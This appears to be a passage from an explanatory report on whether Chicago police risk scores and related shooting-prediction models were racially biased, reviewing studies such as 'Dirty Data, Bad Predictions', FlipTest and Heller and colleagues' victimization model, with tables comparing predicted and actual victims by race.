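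The study compared neighborhoods by wealth, not people by race, and distrust of the police might also explain its result. Vanita Gupta, who headed the Justice Department's civil rights division, said that this distrust made residents unwilling to share information, which made crimes harder to solve (Gupta, in *Head of the Civil Rights Division Vanita Gupta Delivers Remarks*). Detectives might therefore make fewer arrests in a poor area even if they worked just as hard there.

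### Racial differences in who gets shot

Gun violence in Chicago is itself extremely unequal by race, which is the best argument against attributing the whole racial gap in the scores to biased policing. State homicide rates clearly show the scale of that inequality.

| Homicide victims per 100,000 men in Illinois | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 69.8 | 104.3 |
| Hispanic | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| White | 2.7 | 2.5 |

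These figures cover the whole state and homicides by any method, but Chicago has a large share of the state's killings, most of them with guns. Police cannot create a gap like this by patrolling one neighborhood more than another. According to the National Academies, differences in neighborhood conditions, poverty and exposure to high-risk peers explain a substantial part of the difference in victimization between Black and white Americans.

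Besides shooting injuries, the model counted how often someone had been the victim of aggravated assault or battery, for which the racial gap is much narrower. In national surveys from 2012 to 2019, 4.5 of every 1,000 Black people, 4.2 of every 1,000 Hispanic people and 3.5 of every 1,000 white people reported an aggravated assault each year. These surveys include attacks that victims never reported to police. If distrust made Black victims in Chicago less likely to call the police, as Gupta's remarks suggest it might, the police data would understate how often Black people were attacked and lower their scores.

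Gupta said that the Black and Latino communities suffering most from gun violence were also hit hardest by unlawful force from the police. Bad policing and high rates of violence occurred in the same places, so it is difficult to separate their effects on the records.

### "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions"

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford argued that police departments were building forecasts on records of their own misconduct. They used "dirty data" to mean wrong entries, figures that officers had manipulated, and accurate records of unlawful or biased police work. The record of an unlawful arrest, for example, may correctly describe what the police did but be a bad guide to what the arrested person did.

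"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" looks at 13 places in the United States where police had used or developed predictive systems and where courts or government investigators had also documented unlawful or biased policing, and compares the dates of the two. Chicago, one of three places it examines in detail, fits its argument well. The Justice Department reviewed force records from January 2011 to April 2016, a period that includes all but the last three and a half months of the arrest data behind Version 5. The paper also points out that the people most exposed to police abuse in Chicago resembled the people on the list.

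The overlap in dates makes it very likely that some tainted records went into the model, but it doesn't show that they changed the scores much. Richardson and her colleagues did not have the formula and did not recalculate any scores without the suspect records. The Justice Department's central finding was also about force, which was not an input. Unlawful force could raise a score only through another step, such as a false charge that the person attacked an officer. That happened in some cases, but nobody has counted them.

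To measure how unlawful arrests affected the scores, researchers would need to identify those arrests, remove them and run the model again. Without a list of them, researchers could still test how much the scores would change if, say, a fifth of drug arrests in certain districts were false.

### Which inputs were most skewed

The ranking below orders the Version 5 inputs by the strength of the evidence that policing or record-keeping, rather than real differences in conduct or injury, skewed them by race. It does not account for how much each input affected the score.

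| Rank | Input | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcotics arrests | Strong | Marijuana arrests were far more unequal than reported use |
| 2 | Gang affiliation | Fairly strong | 95% of people labeled were Black or Latino, and they had no way to contest it, but true membership is unknown |
| 3 | Arrests for unlawful use of a weapon | Moderate | Police searched Black drivers much more often, but rates of illegal gun carrying are unknown |
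| 4 | Age at latest arrest | Weak | Any biased arrest could affect it, but there is no comparison of arrest ages for similar conduct |
| 5 | Trend in crime involvement | Weak | The department never explained the calculation |
| 6 | Arrests for violent offenses | Mixed | False charges could inflate the count, and a weak police response in poor areas could reduce it |
| 7 | Times the person was a victim of aggravated battery or assault | Little | Distrust of police may lead to missing reports |
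| 8 | Times the person was a shooting victim | Very little | The racial gap is huge, but the injuries are real and hospitals must report them |

Age ranks low more because research is lacking than because any result was reassuring. Age influenced the scores most, so a study of whether Chicago police arrested Black teenagers for conduct that got white teenagers a warning would be more useful than another study of traffic stops.

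## Tests of racial bias in models built on Chicago's data

Some researchers have used Chicago's data to build models that reproduce the police risk score, which can show how the formula worked but not whether its scores were accurate. Others have built models that predict who would be shot, which let them compare the predictions with what happened. The main study that predicted shootings found that its model did not overestimate the average risk of Black people, even though it was trained on arrest records in which they are overrepresented. This result only partly supports the police models, which used much less information to predict a different outcome.

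### Models that copied the police score

In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018), Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson looked for parts of the SSL formula that might stand in for race. They did not have the formula, so they fitted a linear regression to the released scores using the eight official inputs. They included only the 290,085 Black and white people with complete records. Their model explained about 80 percent of the variance in the scores.

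They then searched for proxies in every part of the copy. A part could be any combination of the weighted inputs, such as all the points for gang affiliation plus half the points for narcotics arrests. For each part P, with Z as race and Ŷ as the copied score, they calculated:

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

Association is the squared correlation between a part of the score and race. Influence measures how much that part varies relative to the whole score. A part is a serious proxy only if both are high, because an input can be closely tied to race and still change hardly anyone's score.

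| Association with race of at least | Equivalent correlation | Largest influence found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | Less than 0.01 |

These proxies are weak. The method can find strong ones. In a model of violent crime rates across US communities, it found one with an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. In the SSL copy, gang affiliation was the input most closely tied to race. When the researchers treated it as a legitimate input, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033. They considered gang membership a plausible cause of violence, but Chicago's gang labels were a poor record of who belonged to a gang.

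Yeom and colleagues interpreted the results as consistent with a lack of discrimination. But their measures describe the whole file, in which age accounted for most of the variation. The results imply that race explained less than 1 percent of the variance in the copied scores, but a small average gap can coexist with a large gap among the highest scorers. About a tenth of the people in the file had police scores above 345. In the data used for *FlipTest*, 5,335 Black people and 629 white people scored above that level.

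### A deliberately biased model

*FlipTest* cited the proxy study as evidence that models trained on the SSL file showed little bias. Its researchers therefore built a biased one to see whether their test would catch it. Their model rated a person high-risk if

−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65

with both inputs measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone of average age needed a count of narcotics arrests 2.6 standard deviations above average to get a high-risk rating. Someone one standard deviation younger needed a count only about 0.5 above. In an ordinary regression on the same data, every input except age had a weight below 10.

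The test compares each Black person with a white counterpart generated by a neural network. The network is trained to turn the Black group's records into a set that resembles the white group's, while changing each record as little as possible. If the Black group has more drug arrests overall, a Black man with three might have a white counterpart with one. The researchers then check whether the model rates the two differently. The counterpart need not have the same record, because matching people on their arrests would hide any bias that works through arrests.

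Of the 3,683 Black people whom the model rated high-risk, 1,290 had a low-risk counterpart. Of the 37,877 it rated low-risk, only 4 had a high-risk counterpart. This imbalance is stronger evidence of bias than the total, about 3 percent of the Black people tested, because error alone changed about 3 percent of ratings in each direction when the researchers ran the test on two identical groups. The test also identified narcotics arrests as the input that differed most between the 1,290 people and their counterparts, so it found the bias the researchers had planted. This result is not evidence that the police formula had the same bias.

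### The police score as the right answer

The researchers ran a second version of the test that treated the police score as the truth, counting anyone with a score above 345 as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. Of the 5,002 Black people who were low-risk by this measure but whom the biased model rated high-risk, 499 (10 percent) had a low-risk counterpart, compared with 35 percent in the first version.

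A comparison like this cannot reveal bias that is already in the police score. Suppose the formula wrongly added 30 points to every Black person's score. A Black man who should have scored 320 would get 350, which is above the cutoff. A model that copied the formula would also give him 350, which the test would count as correct. A fairer model would give him 320, which the test would count as a failure to spot a high-risk man. To find the error, researchers need an outcome that does not come from the formula, such as whether he was later shot.

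### A model that predicted who would be shot

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used 12.7 million Chicago police records from 1999 to 2019 to estimate each person's chance of being shot in the next 18 months. They revised the paper in 2024, and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published it in 2026.

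The study covered 643,975 people who had at least one arrest, or had reported being the victim of a crime at least twice, in the 50 months before a forecast. Of the model's 1,411 inputs, 492 described a person's own arrests, 306 described times the person had been a victim, and 600 described people involved in the same incidents and the person's links to them. The other 13 were for age, race, sex and police beat, the small area an officer patrols. Many inputs counted the same kind of event over different periods, such as robbery arrests in the past 30 days and in the past year. The model used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

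The researchers trained the model on earlier periods and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 1, 2018. Every input predated the test period. This avoids the flaw in earlier checks of the SSL scores, which used some of the same shootings both to calculate and to test the scores.

Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) were shot and 417 were not. Their rate of being shot was 19 times the rate among everyone tested and 106 times the rate for the whole city.

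The police list's developers said in 2015 that 29 percent of their top 400 had been involved in gun violence over 18 months, a figure that included people arrested for shootings. Police arrested 32 of Heller's top 500 for a shooting, so at most 115, or 23 percent, were victims or arrestees. The two figures come from different years, and Heller's model was not designed to find arrestees. Still, Heller's model had far more information and did less well on a true forecast, which is a reason to be cautious about the developers' figure.

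### Why the researchers did not predict arrests

In the first half of the 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than 10 percent of nonfatal shootings. A model trained on those arrests would have label bias that nobody could measure. Heller and colleagues point out that Wernick's models had this problem too.

Police records of gunshot victims are much more complete. In 2019 the department counted 2,639 victims, while the Gun Violence Archive, an independent group that uses police and news reports, counted 2,641. The researchers also compared death rates, because if many survivors were missing from police files, an unusually high share of the recorded victims would have died. In Chicago the share was 14 to 17 percent, below the national figure of 22 percent. Neither comparison separates victims by race, but surveys of jailed men, including one in Chicago,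 found that almost all of those who had been shot sought medical care, which in Illinois means a report to the police.

The choice of outcome also limits what police could do with the model, because the model does not predict who will shoot someone. According to the abstract of the journal version, legal, ethical and practical barriers "should prevent" its use to target law enforcement efforts.

### Predicted and actual victims by race

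To compare forecasts with outcomes, the researchers added up the predicted probabilities in each group. For example, a hundred people with a 2 percent risk each add up to two predicted victims. The table combines the researchers' counts of victims and of people tested.

| Group | People tested | Predicted victims | Actual victims among those tested | Share of all the group's victims who had a prediction |
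|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 122,579 | 2,025 | 2,211 | 74% |
| Black women | 77,607 | 184 | 227 | 51% |
| Hispanic men | 48,531 | 354 | 312 | 54% |
| Hispanic women | 20,385 | 32 | 35 | 40% |
| White men | 31,265 | 41 | 32 | 44% |
| White women | 18,452 | 12 | 6 | 38% |

The model predicted 8 percent fewer victims among Black men than there actually were, and 13 percent more among Hispanic men. If biased arrest records had inflated the predictions for Black men, the model would have predicted too many victims among them. Black men made up 76 percent of the predicted victims and 78 percent of the actual ones. Within each racial group, predictions were also close to actual rates at most levels of risk.

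Excluding victims who seem not to have been in the test, 1.2 percent of Black people were shot, compared with an average prediction of 1.1 percent. One appendix table in the paper includes those victims, which raises the rate to 1.7 percent and makes the error look larger.

A third of the 4,244 people shot in Chicago during the test period had no prediction, because they had too little recent contact with the police. Black male victims were the most likely to have one. The paper states in one place that 78 percent of them did, but its counts give 74 percent. Black men made up 78 percent of the victims who had a prediction, so the two percentages were probably confused.

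### What a list based on the model would look like

Heller and colleagues also looked at the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk, a group sized to match the number of people shot. Of these, 486 were shot. Black men made up 91 percent of the list, compared with 70 percent of the city's victims, and Black men and boys under 23 made up 58 percent of the list. The list also had 370 Hispanic men, 5 white men and one woman, although about 13 percent of the city's victims were women. The researchers suggest that domestic shootings may be harder to predict from police data, but they had no information on the circumstances of each shooting.

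Black men on the list had an average predicted risk of being shot of 11.3 percent, and 11.7 percent were shot. For Hispanic men, the average predicted risk was 10.8 percent and 8.6 percent were shot, or about 32 men rather than the predicted 40. A difference that small could be due to chance.

Because the groups face different risks, the list's error rates would still differ between them. Among men in the test who were not shot, the list included about 2.8 percent of Black men and 0.7 percent of Hispanic men. Among those who were shot, it included about 20 percent of Black men and 10 percent of Hispanic men.

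### Accurate averages and wrong rankings

A model can estimate a group's average risk correctly and still rank its members in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example, Groups E and F each have 1,000 people, half with a 2 percent chance of being shot and half with an 18 percent chance.

Police records in Group F show clearly who is in danger, so the model gives each person the right estimate. In Group E, uneven policing has given cautious people and people in danger similar arrest records. The model cannot tell them apart, so it gives everyone in that group a 10 percent risk of being shot. Its predictions are right on average in both groups, because 100 people in each are later shot.

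If a program served everyone with a predicted risk above 15 percent, it would reach 500 people in Group F and nobody in Group E, although 500 people in Group E are in just as much danger. The model gives those 500 people in Group E the same predicted risk as the safest people in their own group, and a lower one than people in Group F who face the same danger.

Heller and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in their model. Because it used police beats, it could account for differences in what an arrest means across the city. It could not account for differences between officers on the same beat, where one might arrest people whom another would let go. Their results therefore rule out large errors in the average risk of racial groups, but not unfair rankings of individuals.

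### How much the arrest records mattered

The researchers retrained the model without certain kinds of information and counted how many of the new top 4,244 were shot.

| Information left out | Victims correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 486 |
| Race | 501 |
| The person's own victimizations | 484 |
| Links to other people and their records | 483 |
| Age, race, sex and location | 436 |
| The person's own arrests | 432 |
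| The person's own arrests and links to others | 383 |

When the model left out a person's own arrests, it identified 54 fewer victims, a drop of 11 percent. Arrest records therefore contain information about danger, even though they also reflect police decisions.

The data did not include court outcomes, so the researchers could not test whether convictions would predict risk as well as arrests. They therefore could not tell whether treating the two differently, as the inspector general recommended, would have made forecasts more or less accurate.

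Leaving out past victimizations made almost no difference, although the police department ranked being shot as the most important input to the CVRM. These results can both be true because an input can strongly affect one model's scores and still add little if a retrained model can get similar information from other inputs. The police models had few other inputs.

The model also worked about as well without race. It identified slightly more victims, a difference well within chance, and its accuracy for each racial group hardly changed. But it still used people's police beats, which reveal a good deal about race because Chicago is so segregated. The police formula used neither race nor location, so it was much less able to adjust for differences between groups in what an arrest indicated.

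### How much applies to the police models

| | Police Versions 5 and 6 | Heller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Being shot or being arrested for a shooting | Being shot |
| Inputs | Eight, then six, plus an adjustment for co-arrests | 1,411 |
| Race | Not used | Used, then left out as a check |
| Location | Not used | Police beats |
| Who got a prediction | People with an arrest in the past four years | People with an arrest or two reported victimizations in the past 50 months |
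| Test on later events | None published by race | Yes, by race, sex and age |
| Intended use | Police visits, though police also used the scores in other ways | Social services |

The number of inputs is probably not the most important difference, though it is the most striking. Heller's team used a simple linear formula with only ten inputs and still identified 419 victims, 86 percent as many as the full model. But they had picked those ten from more than a thousand, while the police inputs left out whole categories of information.

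The difference in outcomes may also matter less than it seems. In Heller's test group, 2,827 people were shot and police arrested 596 for a shooting. If the two groups were combined, as the police did, at most 17 percent of the people in the total would be there only because of an arrest. If the data behind the police models were similar, those models were trained mostly on victims. The share could be larger among the people who mattered most to the police, since it was up to 28 percent in Heller's top 500.

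The study therefore weakens the argument that any model using Chicago arrest records must exaggerate Black people's risk, but it does not show that the SSL or the CVRM avoided doing so. The department could have compared predicted and actual risk by race, because it had scores linked to names from August 2016 and records of who was shot over the following 18 months. No such comparison has been published.

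### A risk tool that police could not see

A related model has helped to choose people for a service run outside the police. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Service Provision Risk Assessment* (2021) describes a tool that the lab began developing in 2016 to help community organizations find people at high risk. The tool uses police data, but the lab never shares its predictions with the police and gives the organizations only publicly available information about the people it identifies. The researchers left race out of the model.

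The tool is closer to the police models in that it predicts whether someone will be the victim of a serious gun crime or be arrested for one, so Heller's results by race don't directly apply to it. The University of Chicago Crime Lab accepts that errors in police data probably vary by race and neighborhood, and considers this a reason to keep such predictions away from law enforcement.

The tool's main use has been in READI Chicago, which offers men up to 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that helps people change how they think and react. The program finds men through the tool, outreach workers, jails, prisons and parole staff. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues tested the program in a randomized trial of 2,456 men, reported in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2023).

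The control group, which got no offer from READI, had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men over 20 months. The University of Chicago Crime Lab calculates that this was 54 times the rate for the average Chicagoan and about 2.5 times the rate for men aged 18 to 34 in the same neighborhoods. The lab presents this as evidence that its tool works, but the control group also included men referred by people rather than by the tool, so the figure does not measure the tool alone.

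The trial found no statistically significant change in its main outcome, an index of three measures of serious violence. The results were much better for men referred by outreach workers, a group the researchers had planned to examine. Bhatt and colleagues report that the program reduced these men's arrests for shootings and homicides by 79 percent and their victimizations by 43 percent. These reductions were concentrated among the men whom the model also rated at higher risk.

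Heller and colleagues report that men referred by the algorithm responded less to the program. They think outreach workers mostly chose men who were likely to accept the offer, and most of those men did not benefit either. The men who did benefit tended to be those picked by both an outreach worker and the model, so a high risk score alone was a poor guide to whom the program would help.
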